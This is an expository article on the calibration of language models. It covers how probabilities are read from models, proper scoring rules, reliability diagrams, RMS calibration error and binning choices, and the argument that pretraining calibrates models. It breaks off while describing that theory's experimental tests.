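# Calibration of language models before and after fine-tuning and ensembling

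## How language models give probabilities, and what calibration means

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, then drawing one token at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People use them to answer factual questions and forecast events, and in both cases need to know how far to trust a particular answer. *Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its predictions turn out to be true. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be true.

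Two common practices change these probabilities. One is *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model further after its first and largest round of training. The other is *ensembling*, in which developers and users combine several predictions into one. Researchers disagree about whether these practices move the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies or further away.

### Three ways of reading a probability

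Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The right answer is Canberra, and Sydney is a common mistake. There are three ways to measure the model's confidence in "Canberra", and in this example, which uses invented numbers, each gives a different figure.

One way to get a probability for an answer is to read it from the model's output layer. Suppose "Canberra" splits into two tokens, and the model gives 0.60 to "Can" and then 0.92 to "berra". The product, 0.55, is the *token probability* of the answer. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers instead take the geometric mean of the individual tokens' probabilities, which is 0.74 here.

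Another way to get a probability is to ask the question twenty times, sampling a new reply each time. Suppose eleven replies are the bare word "Canberra", six are sentences such as "The capital is Canberra", and three name Sydney. Seventeen of the twenty replies mean Canberra, so that answer's *sampled frequency* is 0.85. Researchers usually have a second model decide which replies mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a strong language model to reduce every reply to a short standard answer, then took the share of replies in the largest group of matching answers as the confidence.

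The last way is simply to ask. The model writes "95%", and that is its *stated probability*. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several forms of the request. Some of their prompts asked for the answer and the number together, and others asked for the number in a second turn. A further set let the model choose from phrases such as "Likely" and "Almost no chance", which they turned into numbers with the help of a survey of 123 people. (Other papers use other names. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), for example, has probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized confidence.)

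The token probability is 0.55 and the sampled frequency is 0.85 because the token probability covers one wording of the answer, while the sampled frequency adds up all of them. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, the two values agree apart from sampling noise. The model generates the 95% as text, so it need not match either value. Training can change that text without changing the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney".

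A method can also combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one that stops the model just after it writes "0." in its confidence statement and uses the token probabilities of the ten possible next digits to compute an average.

Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found this when they scored identical answers after different prompts. When a model reasons in writing, the reasoning has often already named the final answer before the model gives it, so the token probability can be close to 1 even when repeated runs end in different answers. Readers therefore need to know which probability the researchers used to interpret a claim that a model is well calibrated.

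### Calibrated, overconfident, underconfident

Much of the research concerns *confidence in an answer*, the probability that the model's answer to a question is correct, as in the Canberra example. The other common case is the *forecast of an event*, where the probability is for something happening in the world and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected thousands of questions from forecasting platforms, where people submit probabilities for future events. One question was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023.

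*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition: a model is calibrated if, for every confidence *p*, the share of correct answers among those given confidence *p* equals *p*. For event forecasts, the share of events that happened replaces the share of correct answers. The definition applies only to a collection of predictions, so Starship's liftoff on 20 April does not make a forecast of 70% right or one of 40% wrong. A calibration result also applies only to a particular set of questions, because a model could be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on arithmetic.

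A model is *overconfident* if its probabilities are more extreme than the frequencies warrant, as when it gives 90% to a batch of its answers and gets 70% of them right. For event forecasts, "extreme" means close to 0% or 100%, so an overconfident forecaster gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% to events that happen 20% of the time. An *underconfident* forecaster's probabilities are not extreme enough, such as 70% for events that happen 90% of the time, and 30% for events that happen 10% of the time. A forecaster who gives 60% to events that happen 40% of the time leans toward "yes" but is neither overconfident nor underconfident, because 60% and 40% are equally far from 50%.

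### Why calibration is not accuracy

A model that answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help the reader find the 300 wrong answers, because every answer has the same number. A forecaster who always gives the *base rate* (how often events of this kind happen overall) is calibrated but uninformative in the same way. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer.

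In an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, using a procedure that requires no knowledge of meteorology.

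So researchers want a score that rewards calibration and knowledge together, and the usual choice is one that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Code the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens (or the answer is correct) and 0 if not. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the probabilities *f* and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

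Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores exactly 0.25, the usual baseline for no skill. The combined human crowd forecast scored 0.149 on the test questions of Halawi and colleagues.

The score splits into two parts. One is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency that goes with it, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The other, *refinement*, measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. Foster and Hart add a third forecaster to the rain example, one who gives 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones:

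| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The newcomer is underconfident but still far more useful than the calibrated forecaster in the top row. The underconfidence is also easy to correct, since anyone who notices that it always rains when the newcomer says "75%" can read that forecast as 100%. Relabelling cannot improve the top row's forecasts in the same way, because a constant 50% does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

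### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier already claimed that nobody could game it. The reason is a line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is *p* and reports *f*. The expected score is

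$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster has no control over the last term. The squared term is zero when *f* equals *p* and grows as *f* moves away from *p* in either direction. If the forecaster's belief is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. With the absolute difference in place of the squared difference, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so the score rewards exaggeration. Calibration error alone has a different weakness, because a forecaster can bring it close to zero by always reporting the base rate.

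This matters for language models because training adjusts a model toward whatever its objective rewards, and only some objectives are proper scoring rules.

### The stages of training, and two meanings of "base model"

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token in documents, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss is another proper scoring rule. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage.

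Everything after that is *post-training*. A typical sequence, which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) laid out in *Tülu 3* and the Olmo 3 team also followed, has three steps:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues with the same next-token loss, now on example prompts and good responses to them.
- *Preference tuning* moves the model toward answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
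- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) pays the model whenever a program can confirm that its answer is correct, for instance the final number in a mathematics problem.

Researchers use the term "base model" to mean different things. Nakkiran and colleagues use it for a model that has had only pretraining. Others use it for whatever model they began fine-tuning, which may already have been through every step above. Halawi and colleagues' "base" model is a version of GPT-4 that they list among instruction-tuned models. In *CALIBER* (2026), "Base" is a checkpoint that has already had some SFT and reinforcement learning to teach it an output format. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses "pre-trained checkpoint" for a model with "Instruct" in its name.

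"Fine-tuning improved the base model's calibration" and "post-training ruined the base model's calibration" can both be true, despite sounding contradictory, if the two base models come from different points in the sequence. *Pretrained model* is the safer term for one that has only learned to predict the next token of text, though the boundary between pretraining and later training is also becoming less clear. The Olmo 3 team mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late phase of the training that produced the model they call "Base".

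### Three views of where calibration comes from

Developers publish little that would settle the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI had included some in its GPT-4 report. Outside researchers have therefore had to study the question themselves, and they have reached three different views.

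Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining makes a model calibrated as a by-product, and that later training can damage that calibration. Halawi and colleagues hold that fine-tuning and ensembling can improve calibration even when nobody aims for it. Work such as *CALIBER* assumes that developers have to pursue calibration directly, either by rewarding accurate confidence during training or by fitting a correction to the finished model's probabilities.

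## Reliability diagrams and RMS calibration error

Calibration compares each probability a model gives with how often answers given that probability are correct. But a model may give a probability of 0.8137 to only one answer in the whole test, which is too few to estimate a frequency. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar probabilities, and the measured calibration depends partly on how they group them.

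### How to draw and read the diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots observed frequency against predicted probability. Predictions are sorted by probability and divided into groups, or *bins*. Each bin gives one point, with its mean predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its predictions that came true on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), except for deviations due to chance.

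When the plotted probability is a model's confidence in its answer, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence, because the model was right less often than its probabilities implied, and a point above it means underconfidence. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, state the rule this way. The rule doesn't apply to event forecasts, where a forecast of 5% is as confident as one of 95%. The table gives the observed frequencies for three invented forecasters.

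| Forecast | Overconfident forecaster | Underconfident forecaster | Forecaster who leans toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| 30% | 38% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| 70% | 62% | 85% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% | 80% |

The overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, starting above it, crossing it at 50% and ending below it. The underconfident forecaster's curve is steeper than the diagonal in the middle, and it starts below the diagonal and ends above it. The curve of the forecaster who leans toward "yes" lies entirely below the diagonal.

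Nguyen and O'Connor found the flat shape when they trained two simple classifiers, Naive Bayes and logistic regression, to guess from the other words in a tweet whether it had contained a smiley. Naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, so it counts overlapping clues more than once. Its curve was clearly too flat, and the logistic regression curve was slightly too flat. Nguyen and O'Connor describe both classifiers as underconfident at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones, which is overconfidence at both ends under the definition for event forecasts.

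A reliability diagram also needs to show how many predictions are in each bin. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with more than 95% confidence on 900 of them and between 50% and 60% on only six. One more correct answer among those six would move their point up by 17 percentage points, but that point looks as reliable as the one for the 900. If it is far from the diagonal, a reader may conclude that the model is badly calibrated, even though it is well calibrated on the 900. Printing the counts or drawing a histogram under the plot prevents this mistake.

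Reliability diagrams come from weather forecasting, where forecasters give a chance of rain and soon learn whether it rained. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability". Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied the reliability of rain and temperature forecasts in the 1970s. For the diagram itself, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) cites a 1983 article by Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg on how to compare forecasters.

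### From the diagram to a single number

A single number makes it easier to compare many models. The *RMS calibration error* (RMS stands for root mean square) summarizes the vertical distances between the points and the diagonal. Let bin *b* hold $n_b$ of the *N* predictions, with mean probability $\bar f_b$ and observed frequency $\bar o_b$. Then

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar f_b-\bar o_b\right)^2}$$

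Nguyen and O'Connor defined the measure under this name and paired it with *equal-count* bins, also called adaptive bins. They sort the predictions and split them into bins of a fixed size, merging the last bin with its neighbour if it is too small. Their main experiments aimed for 5,000 predictions per bin. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used about 100, and *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) used 100. Both papers measured calibration on image classifiers, but the formula needs only probabilities and outcomes, so it applies equally to a language model's answers or forecasts.

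The more common measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar f_b-\bar o_b\right|$$

ECE is usually computed with equal-width bins. In an influential 2017 paper, Chuan Guo and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal intervals. Neural networks tend to be very confident, so most of their predictions fall in the top one or two bins. According to Nixon and colleagues, those bins then account for most of the ECE. Equal-count bins are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse, so each point on the diagram is based on a similar amount of data.

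Suppose a model answers 300 questions, and its answers fall into three bins of 100:

| Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

The ECE is the mean of the gaps, 0.10. The RMS error is the square root of the mean squared gap, √0.0117, or 0.108. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE on the same bins, because its square equals the square of the ECE plus the variance of the gap sizes. The two are equal only if every bin has the same gap.

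RMS calibration error can be much larger than the mean absolute gap on the same bins. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested a classifier trained to read photographs of house numbers on a set in which half the images were unrelated to house numbers. Its RMS error was 22.3%, but its mean absolute gap was only 10.9%, so the gaps must have been very uneven. Two papers may therefore report very different calibration errors for the same model only because they averaged the gaps differently.

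### How the Brier score splits

Squaring the gaps has a further advantage: the squared RMS error is the calibration part of the Brier score. To see why, take a single bin in which every forecast is *f* and a share *p* of the events happened. By the same algebra that shows why honest forecasts score best, the bin's average score is $(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The term $(f-p)^2$ is the bin's squared calibration gap, and $p(1-p)$ is its refinement, which is largest when half the events happened and zero when all or none did. Averaging over the bins, weighted by size, gives

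$$\text{Brier score}=(\text{RMS calibration error})^2+\text{refinement}$$

In the example, the refinement terms are 0.2475, 0.2100 and 0.1600, with a mean of 0.2058. Adding the squared RMS calibration error, 0.0117, gives a Brier score of 0.2175 if the forecasts within each bin are identical. Scoring the answers directly gives bin scores of 0.2500, 0.2200 and 0.1825, and their mean is also 0.2175.

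Meteorologists often follow a 1973 paper by Murphy and write refinement as *uncertainty* minus *resolution*. If the overall share of correct answers is $\bar o$, uncertainty is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. Resolution is the weighted mean of $(\bar o_b-\bar o)^2$, so it grows as the bins' frequencies spread out. In the example, the overall share is 0.683, the uncertainty is 0.2164 and the resolution is 0.0106. Separating good answers from bad ones lowers the model's Brier score by 0.0106, but miscalibration raises it by 0.0117, so the model would have scored slightly better by assigning 68.3% to every answer.

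Perfect recalibration would lower this model's Brier score only from 0.2175 to 0.2058, so most of the score is not due to miscalibration. If a paper reports a lower Brier score after fine-tuning, the improvement could come from better calibration, better refinement or both, and the reader needs the RMS calibration error to tell which.

### A ceiling on the error

The Brier score also limits how large the RMS error can be. This time the forecasts within a bin may differ. For each prediction, let $d_i=f_i-o_i$ be the forecast minus the outcome. The mean of $d_i$ over a bin is $\bar f_b-\bar o_b$, the same gap that goes into the RMS error. For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

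$$\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}d_i^2=(\bar f_b-\bar o_b)^2+\text{Var}_b(d)$$

The variance can't be negative. Averaging over the bins puts the Brier score on the left and at least the squared RMS error on the right. It follows that

$$\text{binned RMS calibration error}\le\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}$$

This bound holds for any choice of bins. It also holds for ECE, which is never larger than the RMS error on the same bins. In the worked example the bound is 0.466, far above the actual error of 0.108. A forecaster's RMS error equals the bound only if the variance is zero in every bin. This was true of the rain forecaster who gave 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day, with a Brier score of 0.0625 and an RMS error of 0.25.

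RMS calibration error can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. For ordinary forecasts this limit is too loose to be very informative about calibration, but it allows a quick check on published figures. A Brier score of 0.02, for example, limits the RMS error to 0.141. If a paper reports an RMS error of 0.20 beside it, either the two numbers describe different sets of forecasts or one of them is wrong. The limit also matters when comparing models of different accuracy, because a model with a very low Brier score can't have a large calibration error.

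### A floor from sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model will almost never get an RMS calibration error of zero on a real test.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a nonzero measured RMS calibration error, because each bin contains a limited number of events. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to thousands of independent events, each of which really does have a 50% chance, and the forecasts are grouped into bins of 100. One bin might have 53 events that happened and another 44. The observed frequency in each bin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}=0.05$, so the expected squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.0025. With many bins, the RMS error is about 0.05.

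In general, if calibrated forecasts of *p* go into bins of size *n*, the RMS error will be about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Nguyen and O'Connor note that this standard error can't exceed $0.5/\sqrt n$. The noise floor looks like this for different bin sizes:

| Predictions per bin | Floor for forecasts of 50% | Floor for forecasts of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
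| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

If researchers keep 100 forecasts in each bin, a larger test gives them more bins. The result becomes steadier, but its floor stays at 0.05 for forecasts of 50%. If they fix the number of bins instead, each bin grows with the test and the floor falls.

The noise floor can affect how people read a result. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested models on Autocast, their collection of questions from forecasting tournaments. With 50 forecasts per bin, they found a calibration error of 8% for the combined human crowd, and 40% and 17% for their two main types of model. In bins that small, noise alone gives a calibrated forecaster an RMS error of 4% at forecasts of 90% and 7% at forecasts of 50%. Some of the crowd's 8% is therefore probably noise, but noise alone can't explain the 40%.

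Nguyen and O'Connor put a confidence interval around their estimates, but it doesn't remove the upward bias caused by sampling noise. They simulate new frequencies for each bin, scattered around the observed ones, and recompute the calibration error 10,000 times. The observed frequencies already contain sampling noise, and the simulation adds the same amount again. With 5,000 predictions per bin, this hardly matters. With 100 predictions per bin and calibrated forecasts of 50%, the interval would be centred near 0.07, further from the true value of zero than the original estimate would typically be.

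A better check is to simulate a calibrated model by keeping the model's probabilities, drawing each outcome at random with the probability the model gave it, and computing the RMS error. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of errors that chance alone would produce, which can then be compared with the model's actual error. In 2007, Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith suggested the same idea for reliability diagrams, with bars that show how much each point could vary by chance if the forecasts were calibrated.

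### Subtracting the noise

It's also possible to remove the noise from the estimate. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, call the usual calculation the *plugin* estimator, because it plugs the observed frequencies straight into the formula. Its bias on the squared error adds up to roughly the number of bins divided by the number of predictions. The *debiased* estimator, which they take from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin:

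$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\bar f_b-\bar o_b)^2-\frac{\bar o_b(1-\bar o_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

For the calibrated forecasts of 50% in bins of 100, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.0025, so the corrected estimate averages zero. In the three-bin example, the correction for the bottom bin is 0.55 × 0.45 / 99, or 0.0025, which cancels that bin's squared gap. With 100 answers, a gap of 0.05 is no more than chance would be expected to produce. Most of the squared gap remains in the other two bins, and the RMS error drops from 0.108 to 0.098.

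An individual estimate of the squared calibration error can be negative, because the correction is right only on average. A negative estimate has no real square root and is best read as no evidence of miscalibration on that test. This will happen often with well-calibrated models and small test sets.

Meteorologists already knew that the plugin estimator was biased. Kumar and colleagues proved how much data each estimator needs. To estimate the squared calibration error to within half its true value, the plugin estimator needs a number of predictions proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased estimator needs a number proportional to the square root of the number of bins. These results ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and assume that every bin has a reasonable share of the data. They also compared the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They measured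 the calibration error on 7,000 images, then estimated it from smaller samples 1,000 times. The debiased estimates were much closer to the measured value, especially with few images or many bins.

The correction is less well justified for ECE, because absolute gaps don't split into signal and noise as neatly as squared gaps do. Kumar and colleagues propose a way to debias ECE that did well in their experiments, but they don't have a proof for it.

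### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Using a few large bins reduces the noise that small bins add, but it can make a model look better calibrated than it is. If a bin contains some predictions that are too high and others that are too low, the errors cancel in the average.

Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a model gives 52% confidence to 450 answers, all wrong, and 58% to 550 answers, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 50% to 60%. Their mean confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is only 0.003. Treating the two confidence levels separately gives an ECE of 0.465 and an RMS error of 0.468. Equal-count bins of 100 would detect nearly all of this error, with an RMS error of 0.44, because only one bin would contain both right and wrong answers.

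Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned calibration error is never greater than the true error. They also showed that, for any fixed set of bins and any model whose output varies continuously, there could be data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. That is the worst case, but they found a smaller underestimate in practice. They recalibrated an image classifier by fitting a smooth curve to its confidence, then tested it on 25,000 photographs. Its RMS error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice that with more bins.

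Sampling noise biases the measured error upward, and cancellation within bins biases it downward. The debiased estimator corrects only the bias from sampling noise. Nguyen and O'Connor called the choice of bin size "a major unsolved issue" and recommended looking at the reliability diagram as well as the calibration error.

When a language model's confidence scores take a limited number of values, researchers can give each value its own bin, so that overconfidence at one value doesn't cancel underconfidence at another. A model that writes out its confidence tends to use a few round numbers, such as 80%, 90% and 95%, and an answer's frequency among 20 sampled replies can take only 21 values. Strict equal-count bins are a poor fit for such data because they can separate answers with the same confidence. If 400 answers all have a stated confidence of 95%, dividing them into four bins of 100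 is arbitrary and adds noise for no benefit.

### Which bins and which average

Nixon and colleagues tested whether these choices change how models rank or only the absolute numbers. They took one image classifier's predictions on CIFAR-10, recalibrated them in eight ways, and ranked the eight with 32 versions of the calibration error. The versions differed in the type of bins, in whether they averaged absolute or squared gaps, and in three choices about which of the classifier's probabilities to include.

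The rankings of the eight recalibration methods varied a great deal with the measure used, even on the same predictions. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number, came first by standard ECE but fifth by RMS error on equal-count bins, so someone choosing a method would have chosen differently depending on the measure.

Their evidence for equal-count bins is that the ranking changes less when the number of bins changes. They varied the number from 10 to 50 in steps of ten and compared the rankings using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. This stability is an advantage, since the number of bins is usually arbitrary. But it doesn't show that the equal-count ranking is correct, because nobody knows the classifier's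 true calibration error.

They also recommend squared gaps over absolute ones, but the evidence is mixed. One test compared how well different measures agreed on which of ten models was best calibrated, on each of three image datasets. Measures with squared gaps agreed with one another better than measures with absolute gaps on two datasets (correlations of 0.60 against 0.43, and 0.27 against 0.20) and worse on the third (0.19 against 0.35). When the number of bins changed, measures with absolute gaps were more consistent (0.54 against 0.43). The link with the Brier score and the proven correction for noise seem better reasons to prefer the RMS error than these correlations.

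Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that equal-count bins also have a drawback. Where predictions are sparse, a bin of 100 predictions may span a wide range, say from 30% to 65%, and errors within it can cancel out. Readers can estimate both biases if a paper gives its bin type, bin size and number of predictions, but they can't tell from a calibration error of 0.04 alone whether the model is miscalibrated.

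### Numerical forecasts

Some questions, such as what a politician's approval rating will be in three months, have numerical answers rather than yes-or-no answers. A forecaster can answer them with an interval and a confidence level, for example "between 60 and 85, with 80% confidence". The forecaster is calibrated if their 80% intervals contain the true answer 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

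Zou and colleagues adapted the RMS error to such intervals. They wanted a model to be calibrated for small numbers as well as large ones, since answers can range from single digits to billions. A model whose 80% intervals always caught the small answers and usually missed the large ones could still have 80% coverage overall. Their procedure guards against this:

1. For each question, the model gives ten nested intervals, at levels of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%.
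2. Sort the questions by their true answers and cut the list into *B* equal-count bins.
3. In each bin *b*, and for each level *c*, find the share $h_{b,c}$ of true answers that fall inside the interval.
4. Take the RMS gap between $h_{b,c}$ and *c* over the bins, then average over the ten levels.

$$\text{interval RMS error}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(h_{b,c}-c\right)^2}$$

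Researchers also tested interval calibration on a separate set of numerical questions, drawn from trivia, arithmetic and similar sources, using four sizes of a small language model called DeBERTa-v3. They trained the models directly for the task, with a penalty that widened the intervals when coverage was too low and narrowed them when it was high enough. The interval error fell from 19.1% for the smallest model to 13.5% for the largest, although it rose slightly between the middle two, from 16.6% to 16.9%. The intervals also became much shorter as model size increased. These models were tiny by later standards, so the method remains more relevant than the scores.

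Sorting by the true answer gives the method a weakness that the ordinary RMS error lacks. A forecaster who knows the overall distribution of answers but nothing about any particular question might give the same 80% interval every time, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of all answers. This interval covers exactly 80% of the answers, but after they are sorted into ten bins, it covers none in the lowest and highest bins and all in the other eight. Coverage is therefore off by 0.8 in two bins and 0.2 in eight, giving an RMS error of 0.40 at the 80% level.

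A forecaster who always gives the base rate on yes-or-no questions has a calibration error near zero, but the equivalent forecaster scores very poorly on the interval version of the metric. The interval version therefore measures both calibration and the ability to tell questions with large answers from questions with small ones, and part of the larger models' improvement may come from that ability. An interval error of 13.5% is not comparable with an RMS error of 13.5% on probabilities, even though the two metrics share a name.

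## The view that pretraining calibrates a model and post-training spoils it

Nakkiran and colleagues made the most detailed case for this view in November 2025. They explained how training on tokens could calibrate a model on the meaning of its answers, then tested the explanation on dozens of models.

### Why the pretraining loss favours calibration

Suppose a pretrained model answers many true-or-false questions with a single token. It gives each answer a probability of 70%, but only 60% of the answers are right. If a model gives probability *q* to answers that are right with frequency *p*, its average pretraining loss, or log loss, is

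$$L(q)=-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*. In the example, the loss is 0.696 at 70% and would be 0.673 at 60% (with natural logarithms). The model could lower its loss by giving 60% wherever it now gives 70%. If such a simple adjustment would help, the model hasn't finished training.

The same is true of miscalibration at any other confidence level. A model trained until no simple adjustment of its probabilities would lower its loss is therefore calibrated, whether or not it is accurate. A model that has learned little about a subject can still be calibrated by giving its answers low probabilities.

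The relevant loss is the loss on new text, since a model can always lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it. Nakkiran and colleagues use this point to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident even though they are also trained on log loss. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often continue training after the loss on test images has started to rise. Developers of language models monitor the test loss and stop training before it rises.

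### From tokens to meanings

This argument is enough for questions with one-token answers. It doesn't obviously work for a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings of tokens, and the pretraining loss doesn't measure whether they mean the same thing. To extend the argument, Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the adjustment that would correct a model whose confidence in the meanings of its answers is miscalibrated.

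Sort all the replies that a model could give to a question by meaning, and let *c* be the total probability of the most likely meaning. Suppose that when *c* is 70%, this meaning is correct only 60% of the time. To bring *c* down to 60%, multiply the probability of every reply with that meaning by the same factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the original probability of reply *z* is *p(z)*, the adjusted probability is

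$$\tilde p(z)\propto\begin{cases}p(z)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most likely meaning}\\ p(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

τ can differ between confidence levels, but must be the same for all questions with the same *c*. Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% takes a factor of 0.643. The adjustment doesn't change the relative likelihood of "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so the average loss on whole replies falls by 0.023, the same amount as for the true-or-false questions.

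Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated on meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. As τ increases slightly from zero, the average loss over all questions with confidence *c* changes at the rate *c* − *a(c)*, where *a(c)* is the share of those questions on which the most likely meaning is correct. If the model is overconfident, *c* is larger than *a(c)*, and a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a slightly positive τ lowers the loss. If neither change lowers the loss at any confidence level, *c* must equal *a(c)* at every level, which is the definition of calibration.

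There is a catch, which is that a language model can't adjust whole replies at once. It writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over the probabilities of individual tokens. Before rescaling, each token's probability needs to change by the factor

$$1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g$$

where *g* is the chance that the reply will have the most likely meaning if it continues with that token. In the Canberra example, a reply that starts with "Can" will almost certainly name Canberra, so its factor is about 0.643. A reply that starts with "Syd" almost certainly won't, and its factor is about 1. A reply that starts with "The" could go either way. If 70% of such replies end up naming Canberra, the factor is 0.75.

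To calibrate itself in this way, the model needs a good estimate, before it writes the first token, of how likely it is to give its most likely answer. It doesn't need information about whether that answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit on top of the model could make the adjustment if it had these estimates at each point in the reply.

They call the full argument a conjecture because parts of it are unproven. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. In 2024, Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proved a related but weaker result, which is roughly that the best network in a family cannot be improved in any way that somewhat smaller networks could represent. Even if a small circuit could make the adjustment, training might not find that circuit. The case for the theory therefore depends heavily on whether its predictions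 come true.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used four sets of questions with open-ended answers:

- GSM8K, which has grade-school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level mathematics
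- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

Each prompt contained five worked examples and called for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics, written reasoning (*chain of thought*) followed by an answer. The models gave 50 replies to each question, on up to 10,000 questions per dataset. The researchers measured miscalibration with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting them into bins.

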